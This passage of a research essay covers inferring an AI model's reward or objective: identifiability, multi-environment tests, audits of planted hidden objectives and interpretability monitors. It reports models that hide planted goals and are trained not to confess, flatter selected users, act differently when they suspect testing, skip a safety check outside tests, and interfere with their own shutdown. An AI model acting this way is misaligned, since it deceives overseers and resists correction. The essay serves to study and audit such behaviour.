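Its headline result is that the objectives capture more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. Chen and colleagues calculated this figure by retraining a model on the discovered objectives and dividing its average true reward by that of the original trained model, so it isn't the share of variance explained. They did not subtract the untrained model's score. If the untrained model scored 0.80 and the trained one 0.90, a model with no further training would already reach 89%. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the ratio, although it has no effect on behaviour. Adding 10 would raise the 89% to 99%.

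Results were more modest in a test with human raters. The raters saw a response from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four others. They chose the one from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 36% of the time and the one from the untrained model 21% of the time. The other two came from simpler ways of finding objectives, which did worse than Obj-Disco. So the discovered objectives capture something about the original training, but raters usually found another response closer.

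In 59% of 34 runs involving a public reward model intended to promote helpfulness, Obj-Disco reported at least one undesirable objective, such as greater willingness to discuss illegal acts. Asking a language model to list the objectives in a single step never found one. The runs didn't always agree. One included "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", and another included "Reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities". Both could be true, since a model may discuss crimes more and endorse them less, but two auditors given different lists could easily draw opposite conclusions. The preference for more detailed answers is a much more secure finding, because all four runs that the paper prints gave it the largest weight.

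### When nobody knows the reward

In every test so far, the researchers chose the training reward themselves and knew which property of the text to look for. Success shows that a method can recover a known training reward, at least roughly, from a model just trained on it. None of the tests measured what the model was pursuing. If a model had learned a goal that differed from its training reward, a method that correctly detected the difference would have scored worse.

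Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, study models whose reward they don't know. They borrow a theory of politeness from psychology. Someone has baked a cake, for instance, and a speaker who would give it one star has to choose between eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The theory gives the probability of each remark $u$, when the speaker's true rating is $s$, as

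$$P(u|s)\propto\exp\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u,s)+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)\,]\big).$$

The informational term $U_{\text{inf}}$ is high if a listener could work out the true rating from the remark. The social term $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the rating the listener would infer on average, so flattery raises it. The presentational term $U_{\text{pre}}$ is high if the speaker seems to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The weights $\omega$ are proportions that sum to 1, and $\alpha$ is again an inverse temperature, which the team fits along with the weights.

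This is soft optimality with a reward built from three known features. That restriction lets the overall scale go into $\alpha$, so the remaining shares can be compared between models. But each share also depends on the units of its term. The human volunteers in the original study rated things from 0 to 3 hearts, while the language models used 1 to 5 stars, and the theory uses the number itself as the social value. The gap between the worst and best rating is 4 for the models and 3 for people, so a model that favoured kindness as much as people do would tend to get a lower social weight.

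The team fitted the theory to multiple-choice answers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models of the time. Models that reasoned before answering put more weight on information than on kindness. The team also followed eight training runs of smaller open models and found that the weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training algorithm.

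With no true reward to compare against, Murthy and colleagues checked how well the fitted theory predicted held-out answers. Its mean squared error was 0.03, against 0.06 with randomly chosen weights. Random weights are easy to beat, and a table of how often each remark goes with each rating might predict just as well without assuming that the models have values. Changing the models' goal was a better check. When the team told models to be informative, or to make the listener feel good, the fitted weights moved in the expected direction in all three model families, and by more than they do in people.

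This shows that the inferred weights change when someone imposes a goal on the model. What they mean without an imposed goal is less clear. Some versions of the question ask what a speaker would be most likely to say, and a model could answer by predicting how people talk. Its answers would then show a human balance between honesty and kindness even if the model had no such preferences. The team also asked in the first and second person, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a model can also predict what "I" would say.

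### What a study with hidden intentions would need

These studies all pool the data for each model or condition and fit one set of weights, or one posterior over the weights. None of them uses EM to look for several intentions in one model. If training gave a model one intention that favours long answers and another that favours short ones, the two could cancel out in a pooled fit, as annotators with opposite tastes did.

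A study would therefore have to group several answers from each session, with the intention fixed throughout the session. The politeness experiment comes close to providing suitable data. Murthy and colleagues told each model to be informative, to be kind, or to balance both. One could collect answers about several cakes, poems and presentations under each instruction, remove the instructions from the record, and use EM to recover them along with the weights for each goal. Asking each question in a fresh conversation would prevent one answer from influencing the next, so the answers would be independent given the goal. With eight possible remarks, three answers per session could be enough if the three goals lead to sufficiently different choices.

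The true labels would then show whether EM had sorted the sessions correctly, and fitting each labelled group separately would show what weights to expect. The same analysis should be run on sessions that all had the same instruction. If EM still found three distinct goals, its success on the mixed sessions would be much weaker evidence that it can recover real goals.

Inferring goals that a model acquired in training would be harder than inferring goals set by instructions. As with hidden personas, the fit would need simple rewards and access to the reference model. To grade the result, researchers would also have to know which reward governed each session, for example by training the model on two rewards and recording when each applied.

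## What further evidence would separate rewards that fit equally well?

An observer of a deployed model has no record of which reward governed each session, and several fitted rewards may explain its behaviour about equally well. Before collecting more evidence, the observer should find out why, because a poor search, a short log and a non-identifiable reward need different remedies.

### Telling a bad optimum from a non-identifiable reward

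The easiest check is to restart EM from many random rewards. If the best runs reach the same likelihood with different rewards, the observer can then compare the policies. If the policies and their shares match across runs, EM has separated the mixture, and the ambiguity lies in the step from policy to reward. If the policies also differ, as they could with two decisions per agent, the observer first needs longer trajectories.

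The comparison has to remove differences between runs that mean nothing. The types need the same numbering in every run, and the rewards need a common zero, as well as a common scale if the temperature is unknown. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the smallest reward and divide by the range, which turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

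Restarts can agree even when many different rewards fit the behaviour, because a strong sparsity penalty will make the program return the same sparse reward every time. The penalty therefore has to be off when comparing restarts.

The information matrix gives a more direct test. It measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves in each direction around a fitted reward:

$$I=\sum_s n_s\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,g_{s,a}\,g_{s,a}^{\top},$$

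where $n_s$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ and $g_{s,a}$ lists how fast $\log\pi(a|s)$ changes with each reward parameter. If an eigenvalue of $I$ is zero, moving the reward in the corresponding direction changes no action probability. A small positive eigenvalue means only that the data are thin, since twice as much data doubles it. Twice zero is still zero.

In the two-state example, an agent can stay or move and earns 1 for staying in state 2. There are four rewards, one for each action in each state, so the matrix is four-by-four. Its rank is 2 because the policy contains only two independent numbers. The two zero eigenvalues correspond to the two numbers in a shaping potential.

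When agents' types are hidden, the information matrix has to be computed from the likelihood of the observed data, not from the M-step's objective $Q$. The M-step treats the responsibilities as known, so the curvature of $Q$ overstates the information in the data. For example, if we see one decision from each agent and fit two equally common types, $Q$ curves in both types' choice probabilities, although the data determine only their average. The matrix test is also local, so it can't detect a separate solution far away, such as the anti-rational agent with the opposite reward and a negative temperature. Restarts can find such solutions if the model allows them.

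The observer can test the whole procedure by picking a reward, simulating a log as long as the real one, and checking whether the program recovers the reward. Success with one reward proves little, because that reward may fit the program's conventions. A better test simulates logs from two rewards known to be equivalent, such as the original reward in the two-state example and the shaped one, which gives 9 for moving to state 2 and −10 for leaving it. The two logs will look alike, so the program will give about the same answer for both, and at least one of the answers must be wrong.

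### Watching the agent in a second environment

More data from the same environment can't remove a zero eigenvalue, but data from another environment can. Cao and colleagues consider two soft-optimal agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. As in the case of one environment, each agent's policy gives the reward once we know its value function. Both calculations must give the same reward, so for every state and action

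$$\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')=\lambda\log\tilde\pi(a|s)+\tilde v(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'|s,a)\,\tilde v(s'),$$

where the tilde marks the second agent. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, these are $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknown values.

The theorem requires the two environments to be value-distinguishing, meaning that if we delete the two policy terms, every solution of the remaining equation has a constant $v$ or a constant $\tilde v$. When this condition holds, at most one reward fits both agents, up to an added constant.

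We can try this on the two-state example by adding an agent with a discount factor of 0.5. At temperature 1, the two rewards that predicted identical behaviour now predict very different behaviour:

| Discount factor | Reward | Moves from 1 to 2 | Stays in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Original | 67% | 84% |
| 0.9 | Shaped | 67% | 84% |
| 0.5 | Original | 59% | 79% |
| 0.5 | Shaped | 98.9% | 99.6% |

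The impatient agent gives the shaped reward's later losses too little weight to cancel the 9 for moving to state 2.

Now suppose we don't have two candidates in mind and know only the policies, which really come from the original reward. Let $\delta$ be how much more the patient agent values state 2 than state 1, and $\tilde\delta$ the same for the impatient agent. We can write the extra reward for moving rather than staying in state 1 in two ways, one from each agent's choices. The same goes for the extra reward for staying in state 2 rather than staying in state 1:

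$$0.686-0.9\,\delta=0.348-0.5\,\tilde\delta,\qquad 0.924+0.1\,\delta=0.652+0.5\,\tilde\delta.$$

The only solution is $\delta=0.76$ and $\tilde\delta=0.70$. Substituting $\delta$ back recovers the original reward up to a constant. Staying in state 1, moving from state 1 and leaving state 2 all give the same reward, and staying in state 2 gives 1 more.

An experimenter can lower an agent's effective discount factor, without changing the agent itself, by ending episodes at random. If the episode ends with probability 4/9 after every step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should act as if its discount factor were 0.5. This requires that the agent know about the risk, be unable to influence it, and value the ending equally in whichever state it happens.

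Changing the transitions can also separate the rewards. If "move" in state 1 is altered so that it leaves the agent where it is, the original and altered environments form a value-distinguishing pair. But the theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the agent is rewarded for arriving in state 2 rather than for choosing "move", the two environments no longer share a reward of that kind, and only a change in discounting would expose the shaping.

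### Checking the environments before using them

Value-distinguishing is awkward to verify from its definition. Rolland and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it is equivalent to a condition on the rank of a matrix:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma T_{a_1}&I-\tilde\gamma\tilde T_{a_1}\\\vdots&\vdots\\I-\gamma T_{a_k}&I-\tilde\gamma\tilde T_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

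Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $T_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$. The condition doesn't involve the policies, so an experimenter can check it before observing any behaviour. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as the condition requires. When only the discount factor differs, it is enough for the differences between the actions' transition tables, stacked vertically, to have rank $n-1$, as they do in the two-state example.

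Even when a pair of discount factors passes the test, Cao and colleagues point out that the result is stable only if the equations are well conditioned. We can measure this by dividing the matrix's largest singular value by its second smallest. In the two-state example, the ratio is about 7.5 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. It rises to about 360 for 0.9 and 0.89, so a small error in the estimated policies could cause a large error in the inferred reward.

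Random errors in estimated transition probabilities can also make a matrix appear to have the required rank when it doesn't. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value to exceed $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}$ times the larger discount factor, where $\epsilon$ bounds the error in each transition table. Errors up to 0.18 are tolerable when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but the limit falls to about 0.004 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

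Observing the agent in more environments can't remove all the ambiguity. If part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, its behaviour can't identify the full reward. For example, an agent that gets an extra reward of 5 on every rainy day behaves just like one that doesn't, because it can't affect the weather. The part of a language model's reward that depends only on the prompt can't be identified for the same reason.

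Full identification may be more than the observer needs. Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward in a gridworld where wind pushes the agent about. But after they had observed agents under four different wind patterns, the rewards that still fitted all gave the same policy under a new pattern. They also simulated a firm that invests while its productivity drifts. Identifying the reward required a matrix of rank 799, and theirs had rank 552, so the reward was not identified. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, two environments determined the weights exactly. They based that restriction on economic assumptions about what the firm cares about, not on the firm's choices.

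### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh study how quickly an observer can learn an agent's reward when the observer chooses the environments. Their agent always takes the best action, and its reward depends only on the state. They distinguish representational unidentifiability, meaning the scale and constant that no experiment can determine, from experimental unidentifiability, which better experiments remove. If rewards are rescaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the number of environments needed to learn the rewards of $d$ states to within $\epsilon$ grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$.

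The procedure first pairs up the states. In each pair, the agent can stay where it is for ever or switch to the other state, and its choice reveals which it prefers. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state.

The observer then gives the agent a choice in every other state. It can stay there for good, or take a gamble that sends it to the worst state for ever with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. If the agent switches from gambling to staying when $\alpha$ passes 0.3, its reward for that state is 0.7. Each new environment halves the range in which the switching point could lie, for all the states at once. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, the observer needs about seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven for the gambles.

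Because no real experimenter can rewire an environment so freely, Amin and Singh also study a simulated agent in a ten-by-ten maze where the observer can only add or remove walls. One square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. The best method they tried with a single maze still misjudged some square by more than 5. Their algorithm for several mazes picks each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as it can. In a small illustration, an agent passes through one square to reach another, and the observer can't tell whether it also values the first square for its own sake until new walls separate the two.

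### When the reward changes with the context

All these results assume that the reward is the same in every environment, which the equations can partly test. In the two-state example, the agent's preference for staying in state 2 exceeds its preference for leaving state 1 by 1 at both discount factors. If the difference were 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, no single reward could fit both. A grid with 25 squares and four actions provides 51 such checks.

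But suppose the agent has the original reward in the first environment and the shaped reward in the second. The shaped reward fits the behaviour in both, so the observer would conclude that the agent had the shaped reward in both environments.

Language models raise a more basic difficulty, because the theorem requires the same states in both environments and a language model's state is the whole transcript. Suppose we change what the shutdown script does. If the change appears in the transcript, the model is in a new state, and a reward that can be any function of the transcript may take any value there. If it doesn't appear, the model will plan as if nothing had changed. Either way, we learn nothing about an unrestricted reward from the second environment. It helps only if we assume that the reward depends on a few features, such as whether the answers were handed in and whether the machine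 is still on, and that those features have the same weights in both environments.

There is good reason to doubt that the weights carry over between environments. A model may act differently when it suspects it is being tested. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of its model Claude often change behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained that way could have one set of weights in ordinary conversation and another when it works as an agent. Equations that assume the same reward in both settings would then be wrong.

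### Audits of planted objectives

Researchers can test whether other kinds of evidence reveal a model's objective by planting one and asking people or programs to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such an audit in 2025 on a model trained to pursue high scores from the reward system and hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

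Because one model is a small sample, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They taught some versions the behaviour through example conversations and others through invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess. An investigating agent, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

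The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read or alter the target's internal activity helped on some models and hurt on others. How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest.

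These rates overstate how often an auditor would reach the right conclusion, because a run can count as successful even if it includes nine wrong guesses. Most of the targets are also patterns of behaviour rather than reasons for it. For example, one model "secretly wants" users to become attached to it, but an agent that noticed how the model steers conversations could probably be marked correct without showing that the model wants anything.

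One of the planted behaviours breaks the shared-reward assumption, because the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, since it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation produced users who said they worked there. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confessing.

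It is hard to say how far such results apply to objectives that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make their models easier to audit than a model whose problem emerged more diffusely. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found an effect that can instead make planted objectives harder to detect. They studied 80 small models with a planted decision rule, such as when to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' general conversation, so they planted the same rules again with a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that reads likely words from a model's intermediate layers, improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. In 19 models from another collection, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with a general knowledge score.

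A planted objective may be unusually easy to find because the training was narrow, or unusually hard because the training broke something the auditing tool relies on. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. A successful audit of planted objectives shows that a method can work, but not how likely it is to work on the next model.

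### Training records and internal activity

A developer who kept the reward function doesn't need to infer the training reward. Outsiders rarely have such records, although a model can reveal some of the same information, as happened with the invented Anthropic users. Even complete records don't show which objective the model pursues, since it may have learned a different goal from the one it was rewarded for, like the maze agent that seeks red things.

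Evidence from inside the model could in principle separate the rewards without a second environment. The policy and the value function together determine the reward, so anyone who could read the value of each state inside the two-state agent could tell the original reward from the shaped one. A language model may not compute such values, though, and researchers who found one would have to show that the model's choices depend on it.

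Current tools are better suited to finding out what a model believes about its situation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

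This applies to the agent that mostly runs its safety check in sessions it treats as tests and mostly skips it in the others. Descriptions that mentioned a test only in the first group would show that a belief, and not just a change of reward, separates the groups. Only a more detailed description would show whether the agent expects someone to notice or thinks that another program has already run the check. Training rewards these descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirm their case studies with independent methods.

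Lindsey reports that, as of December 2026, the team at Anthropic has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely and has turned to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic now uses it in production monitors, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

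### Deciding without knowing the reward

An observer may have to act while several rewards still fit. The usual practice is to pick one of them and proceed as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the decision $x$ whose worst outcome is least bad:

$$x^*=\arg\min_x\max_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r,x),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards that fit the data and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from decision $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

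In their example, the decision is an estimate of how strongly a simulated person prefers one way of driving along a road to another. One demonstration and five comparisons leave many rewards possible, and the preference they imply ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true figure is 0.39. The method also shows that the data don't settle which way of driving the person prefers, since the range includes zero.

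The approach needs bounded rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli restrict them to values between 0 and 1. Without a bound, potential shaping can produce a reward under which almost any decision in a new environment has terrible results, so the rule no longer helps to choose between decisions. In the original environment, this ambiguity doesn't affect how policies compare.

For the model that interfered with its own shutdown, a developer might compare three options, with losses on an arbitrary scale:

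| Decision | Loss if it wants to finish the task | Loss if it wants to stay on | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the instructions as they are | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Put shutdown first in the instructions | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Do that and block access to the shutdown script | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Under the worst-case rule, the developer blocks access. A developer willing to assign a probability to each explanation could choose differently. With these losses, improving the instructions without blocking access has the lower expected loss if the probability that the model's reward favours staying on is below one in seven. Evidence can change that probability when the two explanations predict different behaviour in some situation, as they may under altered instructions. When two rewards predict the same behaviour in every situation the developer can test, the data cannot change their relative probability,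 and the case for blocking access is much stronger.
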